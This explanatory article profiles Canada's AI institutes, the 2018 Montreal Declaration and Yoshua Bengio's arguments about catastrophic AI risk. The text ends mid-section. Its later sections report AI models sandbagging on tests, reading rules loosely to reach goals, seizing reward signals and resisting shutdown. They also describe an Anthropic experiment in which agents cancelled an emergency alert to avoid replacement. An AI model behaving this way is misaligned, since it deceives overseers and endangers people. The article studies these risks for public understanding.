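# Canadian academic AI safety at Mila, Toronto and the Vector Institute

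## What are Mila, the Vector Institute and the Schwartz Reisman Institute?

Mila, the Vector Institute and the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society are Canadian institutes whose members study artificial intelligence (AI). Mila is in Montreal and the other two are in Toronto. Much of Canada's academic research on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, comes from professors who belong to at least one of them. None of the three began as a safety institute. Mila and Vector are two of the three national AI institutes that the federal AI strategy has supported since 2017. The other is Amii, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, in Edmonton.

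### Mila

In 1993, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, founded the Laboratoire d'informatique des systèmes adaptatifs (LISA), which grew into Mila. The laboratory worked on machine learning, in which a program improves by working through examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Bengio became one of the founders of deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses networks of many layers of simple computing units and underlies today's chatbots.

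A second group, the Reasoning and Learning Lab, had existed across the city at McGill University since 2001. In 2017 the two universities began working together under the name Mila, with the engineering school Polytechnique Montréal and the business school HEC Montréal as close partners. Mila says it became a non-profit organisation in 2018 and moved into new premises in the Mile-Ex district in 2019. Professors from Université Laval, the Université de Sherbrooke, Concordia University and the École de technologie supérieure have since joined.

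The 2018 change mattered in practice because a non-profit can hire people, sign contracts and receive public money in its own name, while a university laboratory has no legal existence apart from its university. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* register, for instance, lists Mila under its own legal name as the recipient of federal support for a computing cluster.

Bengio directed Mila's research until 2025. That March he announced that he would become scientific advisor to spend more time on AI safety and international policy, according to Mila's 2024-25 impact report, *Leading in a New Era*. Hugo Larochelle, a former student of his who had led Google's AI lab in Montreal, took over in September. By then Bengio had launched LawZero, a separate AI safety nonprofit that Mila's *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026) describes as "incubated at Mila".

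Mila's website lists six strategic priorities for research: health, responsible AI, environment and energy, AI for science, language and image, and robotics. Catastrophic risk, which now takes up much of the time of Mila's founder, Bengio, is not listed separately. The list is thin evidence of what Mila's nearly 200 professors work on, but it is a fair indication of how broad the institute is.

### The Vector Institute

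Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, was Bengio's counterpart. He helped introduce backpropagation, a procedure that calculates how much each connection in a neural network contributed to an error and adjusts the connections accordingly. His research group later produced some of the speech recognition and computer vision results that set off the deep learning boom. Google bought DNNresearch, a start-up from his laboratory, in 2013, and Hinton worked for Google until 2023, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Who We Are*.

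Toronto had trained some of the most sought-after researchers in the field, but as that purchase shows, foreign companies could hire them away, sometimes a whole team at once. Governments, universities and companies set up the Vector Institute in 2017 to give such people a reason to stay. Toronto Global's *The Vector Effect* lists two further aims, bringing research to market faster and anchoring the AI industry in Toronto. It is a promotional text written to attract investors, but Vector's own mission statement has a similar focus on talent, start-ups and the use of AI by Canadian industry. Neither the mission nor the accompanying vision, which is about economic growth and better lives for Canadians, includes safety.

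David Duvenaud and Roger Grosse, younger colleagues of Hinton's at the University of Toronto, were founding members of the Vector Institute, and both are now known for work on AI safety. Sanja Fidler, another younger Toronto colleague and a specialist in computer vision, was a co-founder and is now also a vice president at the chip company Nvidia. The institute's *Annual report 2025-26* lists 57 professors as Faculty Members, but Hinton is not among them.

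Vector is a not-for-profit corporation with its own board of directors, president and professional staff. Its funding comes from the governments of Canada and Ontario and from industry sponsors, including Google, Nvidia and several of the large Canadian banks. Under one agreement in the Government of Canada's *Fastlane MLA program* record, Vector directly hires machine learning staff for four months and lends them to up to 13 companies.

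Vector's professors already have jobs at universities, and Vector gives them one of two ranks. Faculty Members form the core group. Faculty Affiliates join for three years and gain access, along with their laboratories, to Vector's computing equipment and its contacts in industry and health care; to apply, they must already hold a university post, according to the University of Guelph's *Vector Institute Vector Faculty Affiliate Open Call*. Professors do not need to live near Toronto, and the members come from universities as far apart as British Columbia and Nova Scotia.

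### The Schwartz Reisman Institute

The University of Toronto created the Schwartz Reisman Institute in 2019 with a gift from Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman, a couple prominent in Canadian business. The institute is part of the university, not a separate corporation. It studies technology and society in general, a wider subject than Mila's or Vector's, and brings engineers and computer scientists together with scholars of law and policy.

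The Schwartz Reisman Institute's director, David Lie, is a computer security specialist in the department of electrical and computer engineering, with further appointments in computer science and the law faculty. Sheila McIlraith, a computer scientist, is associate director, Monique Crichlow runs the institute's operations, and Hinton is strategic advisor.

The institute also has professorships named after its donors. Duvenaud and Grosse each hold a Schwartz Reisman Chair in Technology and Society from 2024 to 2029. Both work on the dangers of advanced AI, though the institute has the broadest subject of the three organizations.

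| | Mila | Vector Institute | Schwartz Reisman Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | University laboratory, 1993; two-university partnership, 2017 | New institute, 2017 | New institute, 2019 |
| Legal form | Non-profit organisation since 2018 | Not-for-profit corporation | Part of the University of Toronto |
| Professors | 197 | 57 Faculty Members and 136 Faculty Affiliates | Members of university departments |
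| Students and postdoctoral researchers | 1,222 student researchers | 119 postdoctoral fellows, 1,043 graduate and 133 undergraduate researchers | Not a degree-granting body |
| Main support | Governments of Canada and Quebec, industry partners | Governments of Canada and Ontario, industry sponsors | University of Toronto and founding gift |

Mila's figures are from October 2025 and Vector's are from its 2025-26 report. In June 2026, a press release from a partner, Toboggan Labs (2026), put the whole Mila community at over 1,500 people. Vector's adds up to 1,488. Mila's 197 professors are probably better compared with the 193 in Vector's two ranks together than with the 57 in one of them, because Mila also has more than one rank, with core and associate members.

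Paid staff are far fewer. Mila sent more than 50 employees to a conference in Montreal in September 2025, so it employs at least that many people.

These numbers can also grow without adding new scientists. In one round, the Vector Institute promoted 13 of its affiliates to Faculty Members, which enlarged its faculty without any university hiring anyone. When a professor joins from outside, they usually bring an existing laboratory of students.

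### One professor, several institutions

Much of the overlap comes from the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which are research appointments that the federal government pays for. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity that runs the academic part of the federal AI strategy, administers them. The chairs date from the start of that strategy in 2017.

A chair gives a professor five years of research money, which also helps to train graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. The university remains the professor's employer. CIFAR (2026) counted 143 chair holders in May 2026, all of them members of Amii, Mila or Vector. It had just announced C$24 million for 42 new and renewed chairs, an average of about C$570,000 each. At Vector, 41 of the 57 Faculty Members hold a chair.

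Roger Grosse holds at least five positions that bear on his research:

- The University of Toronto employs him as an associate professor of computer science.
- He is a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, with federal research money.
- He is a founding member of the Vector Institute and one of its current Faculty Members.
- He holds one of the two Schwartz Reisman chairs.
- He works on the alignment team at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. His subject there is training data attribution, which means tracing a model's behaviour back to the examples that it learned from.

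Suppose Grosse and a doctoral student publish a paper on that last subject. The university pays Grosse's salary and awards the student's degree. The student's stipend may come from the federal chair, and the experiments may run on Vector's computers. The Schwartz Reisman Institute can reasonably list the paper as the work of one of its chairs, and some of the ideas may have come from conversations at Anthropic. There is no agreed way to divide the credit among these bodies.

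McIlraith's case is similar, but her extra posts are mostly in public institutions. She is a professor at the same university, a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a Vector Faculty Member and the associate director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute. She also sits on the research council of the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), a federal body launched in November 2024. In Montreal, AJung Moon holds a post in engineering at McGill, is a core member of Mila and received a Canada CIFAR AI Chair in 2026, according to McGill's notice *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*.

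The institutes therefore count their members' papers wherever the work was done. Vector reports 451 papers at leading conferences and journals in 2025-26, and Mila reports 725 peer-reviewed articles over about a year. The universities can count the same papers in their own totals. For example, Vector highlights a system, described in *Nature* in March 2026, that carries out a research project from the first idea to the finished paper. The professor behind it, Jeff Clune, works at the University of British Columbia, on the other side of the country from Vector.

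It is therefore safer to credit research to the people who did it, and to credit an institute with what its own staff or budget produced. By that standard, HumaniBench, a set of tests for fairness and empathy in AI models, is Vector's work because Vector's engineering team built it. TamIA, a computing cluster for academic researchers, is partly Mila's because Mila launched it with Université Laval and the computing organisation Calcul Québec in April 2025.

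Overlapping posts also raise a question of independence. Grosse uses public money to study the safety of AI systems while employed by a company that sells them, and Duvenaud recently spent a long sabbatical at the same company. Such ties give academics access to models and computers that universities could not afford, but they also mean that academic research in Toronto is not always separate from industry. Duvenaud and Lie both advise the federal industry department on safe and secure AI, so the same few people hold several roles.

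### Four kinds of research

Researchers at these institutes use the word "safety" for quite different work. Four terms help to keep it apart.

Alignment is research on making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers cannot write their intentions directly into a neural network. Instead, they train it on examples and scores, and a score is only a stand-in for what they want. A typical question is whether a chatbot that learns from users' ratings becomes more truthful or merely better at flattery.

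Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. This could happen through misuse, or through systems that pursue goals of their own. Specialists in alignment, security and law can all work on the problem. Duvenaud's current work includes the governance of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work) and ways to evaluate future systems. One evaluation question is how a tester could discover a dangerous ability in a model that deliberately performs badly whenever it detects a test.

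Machine learning security is the study of how learning systems can be attacked, leak data or be misused, and how to defend them. Researchers in this field usually assume an adversary. For example, if a hospital lets outsiders query a diagnostic model, researchers might ask whether an outsider could work out from the answers alone that a particular patient's file was in the training data.

Responsible AI is work on the fairness, privacy, accountability and social effects of AI systems in use. Shalaleh Rismani, Leah Davis, Negar Rostamzadeh and Moon, all at Mila and McGill, asked whether existing measures of these effects cover the harms that matter. According to Mila, they examined nearly 800 measures across 11 ethical principles. Most concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, and applied to a model or its output in isolation. Few covered how the parts of a larger system interact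 or how a fault leads to a person being injured.

These categories overlap. Privacy belongs to both security and responsible AI. Tricking a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon is a problem for security researchers, but it could also create a catastrophic risk. The institutes use the terms even more loosely. In its annual report, the Vector Institute describes safe AI as technology that serves the public good, protects rights and "aligns with Canadian values". Despite the word "aligns", this is much closer to responsible AI than to alignment in the technical sense.

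## What did the 2018 Montreal Declaration set out, and what followed?

In December 2018, the Université de Montréal published the Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, a set of ten ethical principles. It is the best-known product of Montreal's responsible AI tradition. Bengio helped write it, years before he turned to catastrophic risk. At the time, four years before ChatGPT, public debate centred on systems that sorted job applicants, predicted crimes or collected personal data.

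### How the university wrote it

The project began at a forum in Montreal's convention centre on 2 and 3 November 2017, organised by the Université de Montréal and the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's research funding agency. At the end, the university presented a first draft by a committee of nine, most of them from philosophy, law and other fields outside computing. The committee also included Bengio and Joëlle Pineau, a McGill computer scientist who directed Facebook's AI laboratory in Montreal.

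The draft named seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. The committee kept it short so that the public could add to it. According to Université de Montréal's *2018 Report Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), more than 500 people then took part in 15 workshops between February and October 2018.

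Many of the sessions took place in public libraries and lasted three hours. After a short introduction to AI, groups of six to ten people discussed a story set in Quebec in 2025 with a facilitator. Day-long workshops in Montreal and Quebec City brought citizens together with researchers, unions and professional bodies, and another workshop took place in Paris. Two philosophy students ran looser sessions elsewhere. At the Maison d'Haïti, a community centre in Montreal, teenagers and retirees talked about a smart refrigerator and ended up discussing cooking as a way of showing affection. Université de Montréal's *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)* also lists a session on AI in the arts, attended by the performers' union ACTRA.

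The organisers wrote 18 stories for the first round, covering health, education, justice, work and city life. In one story, a man named Olivier learns from his phone that one of his 126 "digital twins", people with similar biology and health records, has depression. The health service's algorithm advises him to seek treatment and work less, but he ignores the advice.

Each group worked through its story in three steps. Participants first listed the ethical problems they foresaw for 2025. They then proposed measures Quebec could take between 2018 and 2020 to prepare. Finally, they wrote the front page of a 2020 newspaper reporting that one of the measures had started, which made them think about who would carry it out. One group of eight, which discussed self-driving cars in a Montreal library, came up with a public library course on sharing the road with these cars.

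The organisers had a mathematical argument for holding many discussions. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority vote can be more reliable than a single judgment. If voters judge independently and each has a 60% chance of choosing the correct one of two answers, a majority vote among three people is right about 65% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right less than half the time, larger groups do worse.

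The organisers acknowledged that people who discuss a question are no longer independent, but argued that good information and discussion would at least make each participant more competent. That is a reasonable case for deliberation, though Condorcet's result no longer guarantees anything once voters influence one another. The result also assumes that the question has a correct answer, and it is unclear whether a question such as how much privacy to give up for better health care has one.

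### From a parole story to a clause

In one of the justice stories, Sylvia discovers that her partner has cheated on her. She hacks his connected refrigerator and removes his peanut allergy from its settings. The refrigerator orders unsuitable food, and he is taken to hospital after eating a dish with traces of peanut.

At sentencing, an algorithm compares Sylvia with past offenders, based on her age at her first offence, her earlier hacking, her job, her relationships and the regret she has expressed. It estimates an 80% chance that she will reoffend within two years and recommends a two-year prison sentence and a fine. The judge prefers a new rehabilitation programme. Nobody has completed it yet, so the algorithm has no data to estimate whether the programme would work for her.

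Participants in the justice workshops saw that such tools could shorten the wait for a hearing. They objected mainly that predictions based on past cases don't account for a person's ability to change. They also worried that nobody would be held responsible for a mistake if the reasons for a recommendation were hidden. Five of the eight justice tables included responsibility among their priorities, as did 29 of the 45 tables across all subjects. Participants at a Montreal table, discussing a related story about a preventive arrest, concluded that the final decision must always involve a human.

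The final Declaration's principle of responsibility includes a similar clause, requiring a human being to make the final decision on anything that affects a person's life, quality of life or reputation, "where time and circumstance permit". This clause is broader than the table's conclusion because it also applies outside the courts, but weaker because the qualification allows exceptions where the table's participants wanted none.

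People discussing health and hiring also wanted humans to make the final decision, so the justice workshops were probably not the only influence. Responsibility was already one of the seven values in the draft, and the public made it more specific. Some participants also wanted a separate principle on people's ability to change, but the final list doesn't include one.

The deliberations also split justice into two principles, one on equity and one on diversity. Concerns about whether people could rely on AI systems led to a new principle of prudence, and concerns about energy and materials led to one on the environment. Knowledge was dropped as a separate principle, but the principle of democratic participation now covers much of what participants wanted under it, such as explanations of automated decisions.

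### The ten principles

The final text, Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), consists of a preamble, ten principles with several clauses each, and a glossary. In brief, the principles are:

1. **Well-being:** AI should improve the lives of all sentient beings.
2. **Respect for autonomy:** AI should give people more control over their lives and surroundings.
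3. **Protection of privacy and intimacy:** people should control their personal data and have spaces free from surveillance.
4. **Solidarity:** AI should not weaken the bonds between people or between generations.
5. **Democratic participation:** AI systems should be open to public scrutiny, debate and control.
6. **Equity:** AI should reduce inequality and should not discriminate.
7. **Diversity inclusion:** AI should not make people's opinions or ways of living more uniform.
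8. **Prudence:** developers should anticipate harm and take steps to avoid it.
9. **Responsibility:** humans should remain answerable for decisions.
10. **Sustainable development:** AI should use energy and materials within the planet's limits.

The order is not a ranking. Where two principles conflict, readers are supposed to interpret each in the light of the other.

Prudence is the principle closest to what researchers now call AI safety. Its clauses cover research that could be used for good or harm, and tests of reliability and security before a product goes on the market. It says that public authorities should have access to those tests, and that organisations in sectors where failures are dangerous should publish the flaws they find. Many of these ideas now appear in AI companies' safety policies. However, the testing clause applies only to systems about to go on the market, so it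 would not cover a company that used a powerful model internally.

Another clause, on dangerous publications, calls it prudent to restrict access to an algorithm when its misuse would endanger public health or safety and "has a high probability of occurrence". An algorithm that had a 2% chance of helping someone to start a pandemic would meet the first condition but not the second, although most people would consider that risk far too high. This is a serious limitation for catastrophic risk, where much of the concern is about events that are unlikely but extremely harmful.

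The principle of responsibility has five clauses. Only humans can be held responsible for decisions that follow from an AI system's recommendations, and only humans may decide to kill. People who authorise an AI system to commit a crime, or negligently allow it to, are responsible for that crime. But the last clause protects developers and users from blame when a system causes harm despite being "proven to be reliable" and used as intended, which makes it hard to see who would be responsible in such a case.

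The glossary makes this worse by defining reliability as a probability of success between 51% and 100%, so a system that fails almost half the time could count as reliable. The drafters surely did not mean to excuse the maker of such a system, and the prudence principle separately requires "strict" reliability, but a court or regulator could not apply the text as it stands.

The democratic participation principle has ten clauses, more than any other. Under it, people should know when an AI system has made a decision about them or they are talking to a chatbot, and should receive an explanation in language they understand. Organisations should report errors, security breaches and unexpected effects to the authorities and to those affected. Authorities should be able to inspect the code, and it should be possible at all times to verify that a system is doing what it was programmed to do.

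Some of the Declaration is difficult to apply to deep learning. It says that the creators of a system that makes important decisions about people should understand how it works, but engineers can write down every calculation in a neural network and still be unable to explain why it reached a particular answer. Inspecting the code also has limits, because most of what a network has learned is in its numerical settings.

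Under the same principle, AI research should remain open and accessible to all, which is in tension with the prudence clause on restricting dangerous algorithms. The declaration partly addresses this by exempting algorithms that would be very dangerous if misused from the requirement that governments publish their code. It does not explain who should decide which algorithms qualify.

### No enforcement, and little on loss of control

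Most clauses use the word "must", but the Declaration creates no enforcement body, sets no penalties and does not require signatories to report what they have done. The drafters called it "an open guidance document" that they expected to revise. They wrote that the principles could be given legal form, and they addressed the text to politicians as well as companies and researchers. An organiser quoted in Robohub's *The Montréal Declaration* also described the principles as a basis for new rules and laws.

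In the winter of 2018, participants at 45 workshop tables made 190 proposals. Tables in every subject area recommended new legal provisions, training for everyone, and independent people or bodies to oversee AI. Insurance, private contracts and financial incentives for companies were the least popular options. The Université de Montréal team concluded that Quebecers wanted the state to take the lead.

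The Declaration also has no detailed discussion of loss of control over advanced systems. The word "control" appears several times, but it refers to people's control over their data and lives, or to democratic oversight. None of the ten principles deals with a system that pursues goals of its own, deceives its developers or resists being shut down.

The clause in the Montreal Declaration closest to AI safety is about verifying that a system does what it was programmed to do. Such verification would help detect some failures, but not those where training rewarded the wrong thing.

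The accompanying report makes it fairly clear that this was a choice. Its introduction to AI treats the machine that plans to destroy humanity as a fantasy from films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and describes intelligent machines as tools for well-defined tasks. Its example of everyday AI is Inès, an online shopping assistant that does not understand jokes, which fairly represented the chatbots most people had used by 2018.

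The organisers compared seven earlier documents on AI ethics, including the Asilomar principles, which came out of a 2017 conference that Bengio attended. The Asilomar principles included clauses on catastrophic risk and on AI systems that improve themselves, but in their comparison the organisers stressed that the seven documents were practical and far from the "existential considerations" of writers such as Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of superintelligent machines.

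### Who took part, and did it matter?

Critics raised objections while the project was under way, and the organisers printed several of them. Some asked whether the project was a vain academic exercise, or one manifesto too many. Others thought an ethical framework would help legitimise AI when the effort should go into criticising it. Some also doubted whether governments were able or willing to regulate such a profitable technology.

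The organisers accepted that these questions had merit, but replied that complaints alone would neither stop nor influence the technology, whereas public deliberation might. This is a good reason to take part, but it is little evidence that voluntary principles change what companies do. The organisers also remarked that reports of this kind are often forgotten as soon as they appear.

They also defended consulting non-experts against the objection that the public knows too little. They argued that people affected by a technology notice problems that specialists miss, and that specialists have their own biases. Their first condition for a good discussion was a group diverse in social background as well as age, gender and ethnic origin.

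By that standard the workshops fell short. About as many men as women took part, but most participants were between 19 and 34. Of the 218 people in the published education figures, about 190 had at least a bachelor's degree and only five had a high school diploma or less. Information technology was the most common field of work, with 63 mentions, compared with three for retail and one for hospitality. The figures cover fewer than half of all participants, so the full group may have been somewhat more varied, but the term "citizen deliberation" still gives a misleading impression of who took part.

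About 500 people attended the launch in Montreal on 4 December 2018. CIDOB's *Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database run by a Barcelona research centre, reports more than 2,200 individual signatories and more than 200 organisations. Those numbers show that the principles were popular, but they are weak evidence that any company altered a product, because signing is free and commits nobody to a particular change.

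There is also little evidence that the declaration influenced public bodies. The City of Montréal presents the ten principles and eight recommendations on its website, but this does not show that it adopted them as policy.

Quebec amended its privacy law in 2021, and since 2023 a business that makes a fully automated decision about someone must tell that person and, on request, explain the main factors behind the decision. These requirements closely resemble two of the Declaration's clauses on democratic participation, but Quebec's legislators could have borrowed the idea from European data protection law, which already contained similar rights. A federal bill to regulate AI lapsed in January 2025.

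The Declaration's influence is easier to see in research. *Co-Producing AI* (2025), a paper on involving the public in the design of AI systems, still cites it as an example of high-level guidance. It is harder to turn such guidance into something an engineer can test. The Mila and McGill review found that most existing measures assess a model in isolation. Many of the Declaration's clauses, however, are about what happens to people when an institution uses a model.

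### The organisations that carried the work on

The organisers wanted a lasting institution to continue the discussion. The launch announcement, *Principles and recommendations for ethical development of AI* (2018), mentioned a new international observatory on the effects of AI on society. The observatory is Obvia, a network of researchers across Quebec that the Fonds de recherche du Québec supports. Lyse Langlois, a professor at Université Laval who had helped write the Declaration, became its director. Obvia studies the effects of AI in areas such as health, work and law, but it has no power to enforce the Declaration's ten principles.

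The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI) is a non-profit independent of both Mila and the university. It publishes for a general audience, and its main publication is a survey of the field. MAIEI's *State of AI Ethics Report* (2025) includes contributions from officials from Nova Scotia and Singapore, a London borough council employee, a lawyer, a voice actor and two McGill researchers. This mix of occupations is closer to the mixed tables of 2018 than to the author list of a typical machine learning paper, but the contributors are writing as people with a professional interest in AI, not as members of the public.

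Mila took this tradition in a more international direction in 2023, when it published *Missing Links in AI Governance* with UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The book collects essays on subjects that AI policy had neglected. One of its editors was Catherine Régis, a law professor who had helped write the Declaration. She later became a co-director of the CAISI Research Program, the part of the federal safety institute that CIFAR runs. Her career is one of the clearest links between Montreal's older work on rights and accountability and the newer public funding for AI safety.

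Mila also teaches responsible AI, including a summer school on AI and human rights, and runs an AI Policy Fellowship for people who work on public policy. It runs these programmes alongside technical projects such as safeguards for chatbots. Participants may go on to advise a government or a company, so the programmes' effect depends on whether participants gain any say over how organisations build and use AI.

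## Why did Yoshua Bengio turn to catastrophic risk?

Yoshua Bengio turned to catastrophic risk in early 2023. ChatGPT had convinced him that AI could reach human level within years instead of decades, and when he read the safety research he concluded that nobody knew how to keep such a system under control. He had known the main arguments for several years without changing his own work.

Bengio described his earlier thinking in an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. For most of a career that began in 1986, he treated AI as pure science, too far from human ability to do much harm. When companies began to use deep learning widely, he started working on its social effects, first with the Montreal Declaration. From 2020 to 2022, he led a working group on responsible AI at the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental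 body.

He also read a draft of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about losing control of machines more intelligent than people. Bengio understood the argument but did not think it urgent. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and it would probably work so differently from existing systems that nobody could yet design safety measures for it.

Some younger researchers around Bengio were already worried. David Krueger, now a professor at the Université de Montréal and Mila, told Canadian parliamentarians that he came to study under Bengio hoping to hear good reasons not to fear human extinction, but found that hardly anyone was thinking about the subject. He said it was taboo for most of his time in the field, and researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers.

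### What changed in 2023

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it used language, which he had not expected so soon. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was also visibly better at deliberate reasoning. Bengio had argued in his papers that neural networks lacked something needed for such reasoning, yet OpenAI seemed to have made progress mainly by using more computing power and data. He had also spent more than two years on his own method for closing the gap, so he had reason to think that the remaining gap might be small.

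Bengio therefore cut his estimate of the time until superhuman AI from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20, or 2028 to 2043, as he wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* in June 2023. He was 95% confident in that range in June, and in August he was 90% confident in a similar range for human-level AI. These figures are an expert's judgment, not the result of a model.

His first public step was to sign an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* dates his signature to 29 March 2023.

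At that point, Bengio was mainly concerned with what people might do with AI. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he wrote that he feared political disinformation and the concentration of power in a few companies or countries. He called it technically wrong to suggest that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity. He also distanced himself from "long-termism", which gives great weight to the far future, because more distant risks are more uncertain. He doubted that companies would pause, but wanted a public debate.

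Two months later, his emphasis had shifted to loss of control. He published *How Rogue AIs may Arise* on 22 May. On 30 May, he and Geoffrey Hinton were the most prominent signatories of a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco. Brookings reports that the signatories called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

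The BBC reported in a headline the next day that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. He denied using the word but described the change as painful. He wrote that researchers want to see their work as good for society, which gives them a motive to dismiss evidence that it could be dangerous. TIME quoted him comparing the experience to learning that you had been building a bomb. He also wrote that he often thought of his grandchild, then 20 months old.

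This explains why researchers might resist the conclusion, but not whether the conclusion is correct. Fear for a grandchild could bias someone toward accepting it, and Bengio acknowledged that his own thinking was probably biased too.

### The argument, step by step

Bengio's case, as he developed it between 2023 and 2024, has four steps:

1. AI systems are becoming more capable faster than people are learning to control them.
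2. Training can give a system goals that nobody chose.
3. A capable system with such goals would resist correction.
4. Even a small probability of disaster justifies precautions.

Experiments and experience can support or undermine the first three claims, but the last is a judgment about how to act when the evidence is incomplete.

Bengio thinks the brain is a biological machine, so engineers should eventually be able to build something equally intelligent. He expects such a machine to overtake people because computers can share what they learn faster than people can. Human speech carries about 39 bits per second, while copies of a neural network can exchange trillions of numerical settings.

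In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio argued that an AI that matched the best AI researchers could speed up AI progress, even if it lacked some other human abilities. A company could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it at once, and their work could produce still better systems within months.

Few leading researchers rule out human-level AI in the coming decades. In a written statement to US senators, Bengio said that he, Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, all expected it within a few years to a few decades, but LeCun is one of Bengio's main opponents in the debate over its dangers. Bengio's claim about control is harder to establish than his claim about capability. He could show in 2024 that no reliable method of control existed, but he accepted that researchers might still find one.

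Suppose a company gives an AI system a goal and a written safety rule that roughly describes what it must not do. If the system can easily achieve the goal under every reasonable reading of the rule, nothing goes wrong. If it can't, the more capable the system is, the more likely it is to find a reading that permits what it needs to do. In one of Bengio's examples, an AI told to fix climate change designs a virus to kill much of the population because its instructions did not make clear enough what counted as harm.

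Bengio compares this with corporations. Society wants useful products from them but tells them to maximise profit within the law, which is easier to measure. Some respond by finding loopholes or lobbying to change the law. But corporations consist of people who can refuse an order or go to prison, and an AI system would have neither check.

A related failure is wireheading, a term from experiments in which an animal presses a lever to stimulate its own brain and eventually starves. An AI system that gained control of its reward signal might similarly treat keeping that control as more important than the task its developers gave it.

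An AI system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has more resources. It could therefore try to avoid being switched off even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. Unplugging it might also be difficult, because software is easy to copy and people who depend on the system may want to keep it on. In May 2023, Bengio wrote that no AI system dangerous enough to escape control existed yet. Chatbots had little ability to pursue goals by themselves, but a program called Auto-GPT had already shown that hobbyists could give them some of that ability.

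None of this is necessary for a catastrophe if someone deliberately gives a powerful system a destructive goal. Bengio considers this the simplest route to catastrophe, so he thinks a safe design would not be enough, because everyone able to build a powerful system would have to use that design.

**Precaution.** In the FAQ, Bengio asks readers to estimate four probabilities, assuming that society and regulation do not change much:

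- *A*: within ten years, a midsize company could afford to build superhuman AI.
- *B*: if so, someone intentionally gives such a system a catastrophic goal.
- *C*: if so, someone makes such a system autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- *D*: if B or C happens, existing defences prevent a catastrophe.

The risk is then roughly

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. A reader who answers 50%, 20%, 50% and 90% gets 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 3%. Changing only the last answer, from 90% to 99%, cuts the result to 0.3%. The result therefore depends heavily on the estimate of how well defences would work against something nobody has faced. The formula also treats B and C as independent, although a society careless about one would probably be careless about the other.

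Bengio adds that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost as much. This is true if any one person is very unlikely to cause a disaster. If a million people have access and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one, the chance that somebody does is about 63%. With a thousand people, it is about 0.1%. But if each person's chance is one in a thousand, the same restriction only reduces the overall chance from nearly 100% to about 63%.

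Bengio does not claim that such numbers are reliable. He justifies acting anyway by citing a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10% and thought the conservative response was to play it down. Szilard thought it was more conservative to assume the reaction would work and take precautions. Bengio says that scientists should follow Fermi in avoiding claims they cannot support, but that decisions about public safety call for Szilard's approach.

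### The evidence he now cites

In 2023 Bengio's case for catastrophic risk relied mainly on theory and analogy. By April 2025, when he gave the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he could also cite deception and self-preservation in AI agents, which are systems that plan and act by themselves. He has since said on a World Economic Forum podcast that AI systems "have goals that we did not put in".

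He pointed to a more extreme result in a Wall Street Journal interview that October. According to Slashdot's *A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction*, he said that in some experiments AI systems chose actions that would kill a person rather than abandon their assigned goals. Anthropic had published a test of this kind in June 2025. In the test, an executive at a simulated company was planning to replace an AI agent. The agent could leave the executive to die in a server room by cancelling an emergency alert, and models from several companies cancelled it.

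The result supports Bengio's claim about resistance to correction. It is weaker evidence that training creates goals nobody chose, because the experimenters had assigned the goals at stake. Anthropic also designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, so the test does not show how often they would behave this way in ordinary use.

Bengio cites cybersecurity to support his claim that AI's capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to control it. His example, reported in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, is a group, allegedly backed by the Chinese state, that used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code in cyberattacks in late 2025. He said that AI's usefulness to hackers had grown much faster than the ability to detect and block such attacks. This was a case of misuse, so it relates more to the fears he had when he signed the pause letter than to loss of control.

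### The disagreement inside Mila

Asked in 2023 how colleagues at Mila had reacted, Bengio said the most frequent response came from people worried mostly about current harms, such as discrimination. Three Mila professors published a version of that objection in July 2023 in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which they wrote with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. The three were Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and computer scientist at McGill, and Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar of the Université de Montréal.

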